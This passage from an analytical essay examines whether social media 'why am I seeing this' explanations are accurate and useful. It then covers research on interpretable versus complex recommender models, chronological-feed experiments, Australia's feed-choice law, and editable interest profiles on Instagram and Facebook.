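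That figure is a minimum for this account, because the method can detect only reasons that contradict the account's behaviour. If TikTok tells an account that has liked videos, "You liked similar videos", the statement passes the test even if those likes had no effect on the ranking. The researchers could not see where the false reasons came from. The model may have predicted a high chance of a comment, and a template may have turned this into a statement about past comments. That would confuse a probability with an event, as in the confusion over X's report weight.

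The 34% is also not a reliable estimate of TikTok's current error rate. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* repeated earlier audits of the platform and found that their results reproduced poorly and soon went out of date. Still, this kind of error is unusually easy to prevent. Before showing a reason, TikTok could check its own log to see whether the user had ever taken the action it cites, without analysing the ranking model.

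Users can also catch some failures much more easily than others. Maya knows whether she has ever commented on TikTok, so she can catch an explanation that cites comments she never made. She can see that "popular in your country" is vague, though she can't make it more precise. But if Facebook truthfully tells her that an advertiser wanted people who like video games, nothing on the screen would lead her to suspect that the advertiser had also set other criteria.

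### What people understand afterwards

Explanations may improve people's understanding, raise their trust, make them more willing to accept a recommendation, or help them change what the platform gives them. An explanation that does one of these may not do the others.

In the most relevant experiment on understanding, Rader, Cotter and Cho (*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, 2018) gave online participants different explanations of how Facebook's News Feed works and asked for their beliefs and judgements about it. Every explanation made participants more aware of how the system works. The explanations also helped them decide whether the feed was biased and whether they could control what they saw.

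The explanations were less useful for judging whether the feed's output was correct, or whether the system behaved sensibly and consistently. This is unsurprising, because a general account of ranking doesn't show whether the third post this morning belonged in third place. Rader and colleagues measured how confident people were in forming a judgement, not whether they judged correctly.

People with greater algorithmic literacy, meaning knowledge of how such systems work, seem to get more out of explanations. Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the “Why”*, had 120 participants read scenarios with explanations modelled on those of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants rated the explanations on qualities such as clarity, trust and whether they could act on them. Those with greater algorithmic literacy gave better ratings, and literacy made more difference than the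 platform or the style of explanation.

Alam and colleagues infer that better design cannot solve the problem alone and that users need more education. Their result could also mean that the explanations work best for the people who need them least. A reader who knows about watch time and embeddings can use that knowledge to interpret "Based on your activity", while other readers have only those four words. More specific text might narrow the difference, and the study can't rule this out because it compared only the styles that platforms now use. Participants were also judging scenarios, not posts that had puzzled them in their own feeds.

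### What makes people trust a system

The participants in that study were generally satisfied with the explanations, but many doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. Evidently, people can like an explanation without trusting the company behind it. More detail can also affect satisfaction and trust differently.

WARC recounts that a professor provoked many complaints in 2014 by explaining how an algorithm would correct for differences between markers. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested the effect of detail in such an explanation, in an online course where students marked each other's essays. The 103 students in the experiment received the average of their peers' marks and a final grade that an algorithm had adjusted for bias. One group got no explanation. Another read how the adjustment worked, including its allowance for harsh and easy markers. A third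 read the same explanation and also saw each raw mark and how the algorithm had changed it.

The amount of information did not affect trust among students whose grade matched their expectations. Students who did worse than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanation. Adding the raw marks to the explanation reduced that benefit.

Authors whose posts have failed are much like the disappointed students, and the result suggests that a short account of the procedure would reassure them more than fifteen probabilities for each viewer. The evidence is thin, though. If the students were spread evenly, only about 17 had each combination of explanation and outcome. According to a summary of Kizilcec's questions, the measure of trust also mixed together how well students understood the grading, how fair and accurate they thought it was, and whether they trusted their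 peers to grade fairly. Students who saw their raw marks might have lost confidence, perhaps rightly, in their classmates more than in the algorithm.

An explanation may produce trust even if it has no content. Psychologists have long known that people are more likely to comply with a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested whether this also happens with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food. Some participants got real explanations, some got explanations with no information about how the system decided, and some got no explanation. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones.

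With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. But its result is consistent with the larger experiment on film recommendations by Wardatzky and colleagues, in which people preferred invented reasons to real ones. Both suggest that many studies of explanations lack a necessary comparison with an empty explanation. Suppose people rate their trust at 4.0 out of 7 with no explanation, 5.0 with an empty one and 5.1 with a real one. Only 0.1 of the 1.1-point gain would then come from the information.

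### What makes people accept a recommendation

The earliest research on these displays mostly examined whether users would accept recommendations. In 2000, Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues compared 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation, in a study that *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013) describes as one of the first in the field. Participants rated how likely they would be to see the film after viewing each display. A simple bar chart of how similar users had rated the film did best, while a more complicated graph of the same users did badly.

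*Do Social Explanations Work?* cites a later study which found that explanations could persuade people to try an item without helping them estimate its quality. Suppose a bar chart leads Maya to expect a film worth four stars out of five, and after watching it she gives it two. The chart persuaded her to watch the film but led her to overestimate it by two stars. An explanation that put her off the film would have been more useful to her, but it would have counted as a failure in Herlocker's experiment.

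When social media platforms add "Ana liked this" to a post or a suggested group, they have to choose how to judge that label. If a platform judges it by how many people click, it will keep the label even if those people leave disappointed. Each click also enters the training data as a sign of interest.

Explanations usually give only reasons in favour of the recommended item. In *Why should I not follow you?*, Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020) built a recommender that gives reasons both for and against its suggestions, drawing on a philosophical theory of how such reasons work. In an experiment with users, showing both kinds significantly improved trust, engagement and persuasion. This is good news for designers who want to be honest. But candour can also be a sales technique, so a platform's willingness to admit a drawback is not proof that its other reasons are true.

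### What people can do with an explanation

A reason helps a user act if it points to something the user can change and the change has the effect the user expects. In Guo and Wei's collection, 55% of the cues failed the first condition because they gave the user nothing to do. Another 29% let the user act on the item, such as by hiding it, and 11% led to a more general preference.

Even users who find a control seldom learn what it will do. Only 9% of all cues stated how much content an action would affect or how long the effect would last. When Maya hides an axe video, she may be removing that video, all videos by its author or all videos about axes, either for a day or permanently. A control can make her feel that she has influence, but she can't check whether she does.

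The little that is known about the effects is discouraging. Castleman and Korolova found no significant reduction in ads on a topic after people asked Facebook to show them less of it. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that unwanted subjects often returned to TikTok feeds once objections from an account stopped. Explanations did not help Facebook's users work out what had gone wrong. In the last round of Castleman and Korolova's study, participants received 222 ads related to parenting or body weight, even though some had asked for fewer of these ads. Most of the explanations were generic, such as "You are an adult in the United States", which does not identify anything a person could switch off.

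False explanations may also change behaviour in unintended ways. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, showed people fundamentally wrong algorithmic scores of themselves and found that their behaviour shifted towards the scores. The experiment did not involve a social media platform, but if TikTok repeatedly and wrongly told Maya that she comments on videos about restoring tools, she might come to think of herself as someone who does and start commenting. The label would then be true, and an auditor who checked it later would find no error.

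### Explanation as persuasion

Suppose Maya reads an explanation of why her feed showed her a post, and trusts the feed more as a result. If a false or empty explanation would have raised her trust just as much, the truth of this one played no part in changing her mind. The explanation is then persuasion, like the platform's advertising, because it improved her opinion of the feed without giving her better grounds for it.

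Eiband's participants trusted empty explanations about as much as real ones. Users can rarely check what they read, since 83% of the cues that Guo and Wei judged informative came with no history, log or archive. Platforms also have a reason to prefer whatever wording keeps people satisfied. A platform that tests different wordings on its users could end up choosing a false explanation without anyone at the company deciding to deceive them.

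No audit has shown that a platform chose its wording this way. The faults that Andreou and colleagues found look more like careless programming than an attempt to win trust, and a label is unlikely to persuade someone by citing comments they never wrote. But Maya's trust is equally ungrounded whether the platform chose the false reason deliberately or a badly filled template produced it.

Maya's feed might still deserve her trust, because it follows her wishes and rarely shows her anything harmful. In that case she reached the right opinion only by luck, since the same false explanation would also have led her to trust a feed that didn't deserve it.

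Defenders of short labels reasonably reply that every explanation a person can read leaves something out. Andreou and colleagues acknowledge that a full list of targeting attributes, though useful to a regulator checking for discrimination, might overwhelm someone who is merely curious. Quartz describes people who preferred to be told they were seeing an ad because of their loyalty to a brand rather than their exact purchases, though they also wanted explanations to be specific. On this view, a label should be judged by whether it helps the user do something, and a simplified reason can meet that standard.

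Some of them do and some don't:

| Explanation | What happens if the user acts on it |
|---|---|
| "Because you follow Ana", on a post by Ana | Unfollowing Ana takes her posts out of the pool of followed accounts |
| "You are interested in video games", when the advertiser required that and an interest in photography | Losing the first interest takes the user out of the audience |
| "This video is popular in your country" | The user has nothing to change |
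| "You commented on similar videos", to someone who never has | The user has no comments to delete or stop making |

The label about Ana omits every probability and weight, but it is still a good explanation for someone who wants fewer of her posts. The label about video games leaves out the second attribute, photography, and so is incomplete in the way that Andreou and colleagues criticise. But because the advertiser required both attributes, a user who could remove either one would stop seeing the ad. An incomplete reason can therefore be enough for acting on an ad but inadequate for judging the advertiser. If the second attribute had been a health condition, the user would have wanted to know about it far more than about how to avoid the ad.

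The reply therefore justifies simplified labels, but not the false comment label or a generic reason attached to every video. Its reasoning also implies a demanding standard for simplified labels. "Because you watched this video" seems to imply that removing the video from a user's history would change the recommendation, but experiments with deleted histories show that it usually would not.

A platform could meet that standard and answer the charge of persuasion by telling users why they see a post and what would change if that reason no longer applied. For example, it could tell Maya, "You are seeing this because you follow Ana. If you unfollow her, her posts will appear here only as occasional suggestions." This explanation is still short, and Maya can find out within a week whether it is true.

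## Does an accurate feed have to be hard to understand?

Even if every label on a feed were true, nobody could read the ranking model behind it. A platform could instead rank posts in a way that people understand without labels. A common objection is that such a feed would serve its users worse. It rests on three premises:

1. The models that predict behaviour best are too complex to read.
2. People cannot understand what a model does unless they can follow how it works.
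3. Users value the accuracy that a platform loses by simplifying its model.

If all three are true, an understandable feed gives people less of something they value. But it is worse overall only if they also prefer the extra accuracy to understanding the feed, which the objection assumes.

### Breiman, Rudin and the many good models

The statistician Leo Breiman argued for complex models in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He gave decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which take a vote among many such trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. In one of his examples, researchers wanted to predict which of 155 hepatitis patients would die. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, had an error rate of 17.4%.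 A random forest had an error rate of 12.3%, or about eight fewer mistakes among 155 patients.

Breiman still valued understanding. He thought a more accurate model gave better information about the disease, and that researchers could extract it afterwards, for example by scrambling one feature's values and seeing how much worse the predictions became.

Others later used an idea from the same essay against its main claim. Suppose a researcher has 30 features and wants the best weighted sum of five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five. Breiman observed that many of these sums usually predict almost equally well, though each implies that different features matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

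The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is more hopeful. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that if many models are about equally accurate, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A program that searches for short lists of rules found a list that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three.

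Rudin gives a good reason to look for a readable model, though she does not prove that one always exists. Her reason is stronger when the features have meanings of their own, like age or the number of earlier offences. Feeds are much less promising, because their models rely on embeddings. Maya could not understand even a three-line rule if it were about the 37th entry of an embedding.

The number of "equally accurate" models also depends on how much accuracy whoever uses the model is willing to lose. A court might accept one more mistake per hundred cases in exchange for a rule that a defendant can check. Platforms run month-long tests to detect changes of a fraction of one percent, and by that standard few models are as good as the best one.

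The noise in users' behaviour favours Rudin even here. Semenova and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisier outcomes tend to leave more models nearly tied in accuracy. Whether one person likes one post is among the noisiest outcomes, so a readable model is more likely to exist that is about as accurate as a complex one, though someone would still have to find it.

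### Simple methods against neural networks

Researchers who test recommenders on public data have found that complexity often doesn't improve accuracy. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found 26 papers that proposed new neural recommenders at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and could reproduce only 12 with reasonable effort. They then ran older methods on the same data, trying 50 settings for each. Nearest-neighbour and similarly simple methods beat 8 of the 12 neural models. Adding other established methods, such as linear models, raised the number to 11. The twelfth model was clearly better on only one dataset.

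Nearest-neighbour methods are easy to follow. One version treats two videos as similar if the same people liked both:

similarity = number who liked both ÷ √(number who liked the first × number who liked the second)

Suppose 400 people liked a video about restoring an axe, 100 liked one about sharpening chisels, and 60 liked both. The similarity between the videos is 60 ÷ √(400 × 100), or 0.30. The system decides whether to recommend the chisel video to Maya by adding up its similarity to each video she has liked. If she has liked the axe video and a bicycle repair video whose similarity to the chisel video is 0.05, the score is 0.35. "Mostly because you liked the axe video" would be a faithful explanation, since that video contributed 0.30 of the 0.35. The system could show this explanation without using a separate method to estimate the causes afterwards.

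The 8 wins by nearest neighbours and similar methods are better evidence for Rudin's view than the older methods' full 11 wins out of 12, because some of the older methods that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used are not readable. Matrix factorisation, for example, uses embeddings that have no more meaning than a neural network's. Another method is a linear model with one weight for every pair of items, which would need more than 300 million weights for the roughly 18,000 films in the ratings that Netflix published in 2006. A person could trace one recommendation through such a model, but nobody could read all of it.

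The researchers attribute the many published claims of progress to comparisons with weak or badly tuned older methods. Bekavac and Mayer cite work by Hidasi and Czapp, who found that results can also change materially depending on whose version of a standard method researchers run.

These tests also differ greatly from a live feed. The models filled in a table of which users had interacted with which items, usually without the text of a post, the time of day or the order of a user's actions. The tests predate the large sequence models that platforms now use.

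### Live tests of large sequence models

Platforms compare models with A/B tests, which give the new model to one random group of users and the old model to another. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Zhai and colleagues introduced Meta's HSTU, a sequence model related to the transformer, with up to 1.5 trillion internal numbers. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes 30-day tests of a successor to HSTU on a video service that reaches billions of people a day. In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues report on a transformer that now ranks most of LinkedIn's feed. *TransX Technical Report* (2026) covers another sequence model in commercial use.

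*Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports the largest gain, from the shopping site 1688. The site tested a generative recommender, which produces the next item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model produces words.

| New model | Old model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HSTU, Meta | Neural network with many separate features | +12.4% on a main engagement measure |
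| Transformer, LinkedIn | Earlier neural network | +2.10% time spent, +3.52% likes, comments or reshares |
| Successor to HSTU, video service | HSTU | +4.11% viewing, +0.217% and +0.037% on broad measures such as visits or daily users |
| TransX | HSTU | +6.02% click rate, +0.08% feed views |
| Generative recommender, 1688 | Non-generative recommender | +25.3% value of sales |

Users could not have read any of the old models in the table. The figures therefore measure what platforms gain by replacing one complex model with a more complex one, not what they would lose by switching to a readable one. That loss is presumably larger than the gain from any single upgrade, since a readable model would also give up the gains from earlier upgrades. Companies also have little reason to publish tests in which the bigger model failed.

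The gains seem to come from information that simple methods leave out. TransX was most helpful to people with long histories, as would be expected if it finds patterns in the order of hundreds of actions. This also explains how simple methods could do well on small public tables but lose on a platform with billions of users.

The gains shrink as the measure gets broader. People watched 4.11% more on the video service, but visits rose only 0.217%. For someone who opens an app once a day, that would mean one extra visit every 15 months. An individual user would never notice the difference, but a platform with billions of users has good reason to want it.

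The models that best predict behaviour on a large feed are probably too complex for people to understand. The evidence for this is indirect and does not apply to every recommender. A small site with a few thousand items should try a nearest-neighbour method before it concludes that it needs a model nobody can understand.

### Predicting a feed without following its calculations

Popowski and colleagues reject the objection's assumption that people must understand how a model works to predict what it will do. Most people can guess whether a large language model will label a post as political, though none of them could follow its calculations. They already have the concept of politics, and the model applies it much as they do.

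The researchers propose that people can accurately predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three criteria:

- **Available:** the concept behind the algorithm comes readily to mind when people see its results.
- **Compact:** people can hold its behaviour in their heads as a single idea.
- **Aligned:** people who apply that idea themselves get the same results as the algorithm.

The criteria correspond to three steps in forming a mental model, a person's working picture of how a system behaves. The person has to notice what the system responds to, combine this into one idea, and use that idea to predict what the system will do in a new case. Failing at any step should make the prediction unreliable.

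To test this, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States and wrote 25 rules for ordering posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts from X ordered by one of the rules, without being told the rule. The feed showed posts that the rule ranked very high, then posts it ranked very low. Participants next practised predicting which of two posts the rule would rank higher, and learned after each pair whether they were right. Finally, they made the same kind of prediction about posts they had not seen, without feedback.

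| Rule | How the computer applies it | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Most likes first | Reads a number | None |
| Newest first | Reads a date | None |
| Most severely toxic first | Neural network | None |
| Best written first | GPT-4o | None |
| Most first-person pronouns first | Counts words | Available |
| Highest share of odd digits in the engagement figures first | Counts digits | Available |
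| (Likes − 20 × retweets) ÷ views, highest first | Simple arithmetic | Compact |
| Most likes first, with random noise added | Reads a number and changes it | Aligned |

Participants chose correctly 85% of the time for the five rules that met all three criteria and 54% of the time for the other twenty. Guessing would have given 50%. Even the hardest of the five rules had a higher accuracy (79.6%) than the easiest of the twenty (61.6%). Meeting only one or two criteria brought no statistically significant improvement.

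A rule's complexity was a poor guide to whether participants could predict its results. They did not work out the rule about odd digits, which is simple enough for a child to apply by hand. They did predict GPT-4o's judgements of writing quality and a neural network's toxicity scores well, though both take an enormous amount of calculation.

The two simple kinds of failure need different remedies. People failed to predict the pronoun rule because it didn't occur to them, so a platform could fix that with the sentence "We put posts with the most first-person pronouns at the top." Participants who described their rule completely correctly, whichever it was, got 97.5% of their answers right. A sentence would help less with the formula that uses likes, retweets and views, because readers would still have to do the arithmetic for each post.

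This is useful for deciding when an explanation is worth writing. If a post's author rarely gets replies, a real platform may promote the post to someone likely to reply. Few users would guess that this is why they saw the post, but they would understand it at once if told.

### What 85% measures

A person can make correct predictions without having found the right rule. Of the participants who had one of the five predictable rules, 61% described it completely or nearly correctly. Many of the others did well because their wrong idea gave the same answers as the real rule. In the feed ranked by likes, ranking by replies would have given the same order for every pair the researchers compared. In the feed ranked by writing quality, putting the least toxic posts first would have given the same order for 85% of pairs. Someone who believed that this feed demoted rude posts could score well on the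 test and still be wrong about where it would rank a well-written insult.

Participants mostly based their first guesses about the rule on what they could see. When the rule had nothing to do with engagement, 44% still thought likes, replies or similar figures played a part. Participants whose idea of the rule was completely wrong were right 55% of the time. Some held on to a failing idea by adding features until it was too vague to disprove. This may be why users of real platforms hold several conflicting folk theories at once.

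The test was easier than predicting Maya's feed in several ways. All the posts were about politics, so differences in tone or quality stood out. The rules were the same for everybody and never changed. Participants had practice with feedback, which platforms don't give. They also chose between posts that their rule ranked far apart. Maya's posts A and B were almost tied, and an 85% success rate on distant pairs is weak evidence of how well people would do on pairs that close.

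The alignment criterion is also nearly circular. An algorithm is aligned if people who apply its concept get the same results as it does, which is almost the same as predicting it. Five of the ten rules that failed this criterion failed because the researchers had added random noise, so nobody could have predicted them perfectly. The findings on availability and compactness are more informative, because a rule can fail either criterion and still be perfectly regular.

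Even with these limits, the experiment shows that people can understand what a model does without following how it works, if understanding means being able to predict. It doesn't show what people need for other purposes. Popowski and colleagues give the example of someone who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery. That person needs to know exactly which posts the platform considers acceptable, and "it hides inappropriate content" is too rough to help.

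### Why engagement feeds are hard to predict

Ordinary feeds do well on availability, because people know that platforms rank by engagement and can see the numbers of likes and replies on the screen. They do worse on the other two criteria.

In X's formula, the single word "engagement" stands for a long list of separate predictions, each with its own weight. It doesn't cover the filters, the limits on repeated authors or the boosts for new posts, which also affect the feed. Even a user who knew every part could not reproduce the result, because it depends on how much each part counts.

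The visible numbers can also mislead, because the platform doesn't rank posts by them. A post with 50,000 likes can rank below one with 12 in Maya's feed if the model predicts that she will reply to the second.

The researchers suggest that personalisation might make a feed easier to predict, because "it picks what I like" is a single familiar idea and each user knows what they like. They did not test this. Maya's two posts show how the idea can fail, because the model gave post A the better chance of a like but the feed showed post B first.

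The researchers propose that platforms show a score with each post or explain more precisely how much each kind of engagement counts, though they expect platforms to worry about people gaming the system. X has since published its weights, and many readers soon concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The more precise information gave them a compact but wrong idea of what the feed rewards.

### When people can see the workings

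If people understand a model by following its workings, those who can see the workings should use it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), in experiments with about 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some could see the features' weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price.

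People who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at following those estimates when they were good. For a very unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's estimated price was much too high. People who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

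The result weakens the argument that readable models protect against errors, though an apartment model has little in common with a feed and participants had no stake in the prices. To catch an error, a person has to look for what is odd about the case, and a table of weights may distract them from it. A platform that printed fifteen weighted probabilities beside each post could distract its users in the same way.

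The experiment weakens Rudin's court example less than it might seem to. A defendant who reads the three-line rule can check whether it used the right age and the right number of offences. The experiment tested whether people notice that a model is wrong about an unusual case, which is a different and harder task.

### Experiments with chronological feeds

The remaining question is whether users value the accuracy they would lose with a simpler feed. The best evidence comes from experiments that replaced ranking by prediction with a feed that shows the newest posts first. Such a feed is an extreme simplification, but it is easy to run and easy to understand.

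The largest experiments took place around the 2020 American election. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, a random group on each platform had a chronological feed. On Facebook, people with the normal feed spent 73% more time than the average American user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time there than the normal group (1 − 1.37 ÷ 1.73). On Instagram, the two groups spent 107% and 84% more time than the average user, a difference of about 11%. Some participants spent more time on other apps instead.

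Both groups with chronological feeds also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, while the Facebook group saw fewer uncivil posts. None of this measurably changed their political attitudes or knowledge. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study. The normal feed was therefore filtering out untrustworthy sources unusually well, so the comparison may not hold at other times.

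These results support what platforms have long said. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and others repeatedly claim people say they prefer feeds without an algorithm but engage less when given such a feed. He asks whether less engagement is bad. A fall of 21% could mean that people missed something they valued or that they escaped a habit, and time spent can't distinguish the two, as the model of the impulsive and reflective selves showed.

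An older experiment gives a better clue: in 2018, Facebook turned ranking almost completely off for 0.05% of its users. According to an internal report that Alex Kantrowitz described in his newsletter *Big Technology* in 2021, engagement fell significantly and people hid 50% more posts. Because hiding a post is deliberate, a rise that large suggests that people liked the chronological feed less. They also scrolled further, and Facebook made more money from advertising. In this case the simpler feed was apparently worse for users and better for short-term revenue, the opposite of what critics of ranking usually assume.

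Asking people about individual posts gives a more mixed answer. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues had about 800 Twitter users rate posts the algorithm had picked for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. They did not prefer its political posts, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side. The value of ranking therefore depends on the subject, which an average over the whole feed does not show.

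In the most recent large experiment, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and more conservative on several issues. People who moved the other way showed no comparable change in their views.

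The researchers attribute this difference to what users did while the algorithm was on. It showed them more conservative activists, some users followed those accounts, and the accounts stayed in their feeds after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed may therefore not be fully understandable. Maya would know why each post was there ("you follow the author, and this is new"), but a model she never understood may have considerably influenced which accounts she follows.

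### What the newest-first rule leaves out

People who hide more posts in a chronological feed may be reacting to how much some accounts post. Suppose Maya follows 95 people who each post once a day and five news outlets that each post 40 times. That makes 295 posts a day, 200 of them from the outlets. If she reads the latest 60 when she opens the app in the evening, about 41 will come from the outlets. If posting times are spread evenly, the one post from her sister, who is among the 95, has only a 20% chance of being in those 60.

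The photos are missing because Maya's sister posted them too early, and that explanation is complete and easy to follow. Maya may still prefer a feed that shows her the photos for reasons she can't follow. Eslami's participants were upset about the same kind of gap, though theirs was in a ranked feed.

But a platform could solve Maya's problem without a trillion-parameter model by showing one post per account before it shows a second from anyone. This rule makes no predictions, and people would understand it immediately. These experiments all compare a highly complex feed with a crude one, so they don't measure how much of the difference a better simple rule would recover. The 21% fall in time spent on Facebook is an estimate of the effect of one simplification, and other understandable feeds could well reduce time spent by less.

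Users therefore seem to value some of what prediction adds. They probably value it less than the engagement figures suggest, and the amount differs between family photos and political arguments.

### Australia's choice of feed

Australia will soon offer the choice nationwide. Its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The law mainly requires online services to prevent foreseeable harm, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. The opposition and the American ambassador warned that it would lead to censorship of lawful speech, but that objection concerns the duty to prevent harm more than the part about feeds.

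The government promised users a choice of feed, which is weaker than the switch to chronological defaults that campaigners had asked for and some coverage described. Under the draft law, which Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* announced in September, platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose whether they see recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow by default. The announcement does not mention chronological order. Rintoul, in *Social media laws*, reports that the communications minister, Anika Wells, also said the algorithm would not become an "opt-in" default and that users would get a pop-up box with a clear choice. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, likewise describes the law that passed as giving users a right to opt out.

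GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that choosing the second option determines which accounts the posts come from, but not how the platform orders them. The minister can still make rules about which services must offer the choice and how the controls work, and the transition period is 12 months.

The order of posts affects how well users can understand a feed. If a platform ranks posts from followed accounts with its usual model, "because you follow Ana" will be true of every post by Ana and will explain why it *could* appear, but not why Maya saw this one and missed yesterday's. Maya gets 295 posts a day and has time for 60, so that is most of what she would want to know. Instagram already ranks posts from followed accounts with a complex model, so this is a real problem. A rule requiring newest-first order within the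 chosen feed would solve it, but would also push her sister's photos below the news.

The law fixes a common problem with existing controls. A separate "Following" tab is of limited use if the app returns to recommendations at every visit, so the government wants a platform to respect the person's choice each time they open the app.

Australia's experience will be weaker evidence of what users value than a randomised experiment would be. People who choose the simpler feed will differ from those who don't, perhaps because they already dislike recommendations, so comparing the two groups will mix the effect of the feed with the effect of who chose it. How many people choose the simpler feed, and how many switch back after a month, will still be informative because, unlike clicks on single posts, these are decisions about a whole feed.

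### Which premises survive

The models that best predict engagement on a large platform are probably too complex to read, and users probably do value some of their accuracy. But the objection also wrongly assumes that people must follow a model's workings to understand what it does. A feed could use a very complex model and still be predictable, as long as the model measures something people recognise.

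An understandable feed therefore involves a different trade-off from the one the objection describes. A platform could keep its neural networks, but it would have to rank by one or two qualities that users can name instead of a mixture of fifteen or more predicted actions. That could reduce engagement more than using a simpler model of the same goal would, and companies that count a 0.2% gain as a success will be reluctant to do it.

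A field experiment has shown that part of this can be done. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension and a language model to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of about 1,250 people. Those who saw fewer such posts grew slightly warmer towards the other party. Most people could apply the rule "hostile political posts go lower" themselves, at least in clear cases, even though a large language model does the sorting.

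The extension only adjusted the order that X's own model had produced, so the feed as a whole was no easier to predict. To make its feed predictable, a platform would have to let a rule like this decide most of the order and add few other rules. In the experiment with 25 rules, one rule combined engagement, factual style and toxicity in a complicated way. People could recognise each quality separately but could not predict the combination.

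## Letting users see and edit what the system infers

When Maya asks "Why am I seeing this?", a platform can show her the interests it has inferred from her behaviour, such as "tool restoration", "cycling" and "quick recipes", and let her change them, rather than give a reason for the particular post. If she wants the axe videos to stop, editing this list is more useful than a reason. It can also teach her how the feed works, provided she can see what her changes do.

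The computer scientist Judy Kay calls a system "scrutable" if users can inspect and correct what it has recorded about them. A scrutable profile is one that the user can read and edit, and that the system relies on when choosing what to show. Users can easily check whether they can read and edit a profile, but they can't easily check whether the system relies on it.

### What an edit can teach

Suppose Maya deletes "cycling" from her list. If the ranking model receives nothing about her except the list, its input no longer favours cycling posts. If it also receives her history, the 40 cycling videos she has finished still count in favour of those posts. If a separate program wrote the list only for her to read, the deletion doesn't affect the ranking unless engineers have built a way to pass it back to the model. Such a list translates the model's unnamed numbers into words, and the translation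 may be inaccurate.

Even when a control works, users can have trouble telling, because feeds vary without any edit. Suppose 15% of Maya's posts are about cycling. After her edit she looks at 20 posts and finds only one about cycling. She may conclude that the edit worked, but she had an 18% chance of seeing one or none without it. If she looked at 100 posts and found five, the chance of seeing so few without the edit would be below 0.2%, but hardly anyone counts that many posts.

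Maya would learn more from a page that recalculates her recommendations when she changes a setting. *Bluesky For You feed playground* does this for Bluesky, a social network where outside developers can supply their own feeds. The feed finds posts the user liked, then other people who liked them, then what else those people liked. One setting penalizes popular posts by dividing each post's score by its popularity raised to a chosen power. Suppose a famous post has a score of 10 and a popularity of 100, and an obscure one has a score of 4 and a popularity of 4. With the penalty off, the famous post ranks higher. With a power of 0.5, the scores become 10 ÷ 10 = 1 and 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so the obscure post ranks higher. The user's profile in this feed is just their list of likes, so it needs no translation.

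People who own the whole system may still be unable to read its profile of them. Adam Wiggins trained a model for a personal Bluesky feed on 977 examples. Of the model's 1,555 internal numbers, 1,536 belong to an embedding and only 19 to separate features, so even he would struggle to edit it by hand.

### Meta's editable lists

Instagram began testing "Your Algorithm" in October 2025 for Reels, its short videos. It added the feature to Explore in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, according to *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026). Instagram lists topics based on what the user has done in the app, and the user can edit the list. Social Media Today reports that tapping a topic brings up sample videos, so Maya can see what a label like "fitness" covers. A change in Reels also applies in Explore.

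On 13 October 2026, Facebook added a chatbot prompt to its own version, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. Users can write what they want to see more or less of, and Facebook says recommendations respond immediately. When someone taps "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they disliked. This is an improvement because the tap alone doesn't show whether the problem was the subject, the author or the style.

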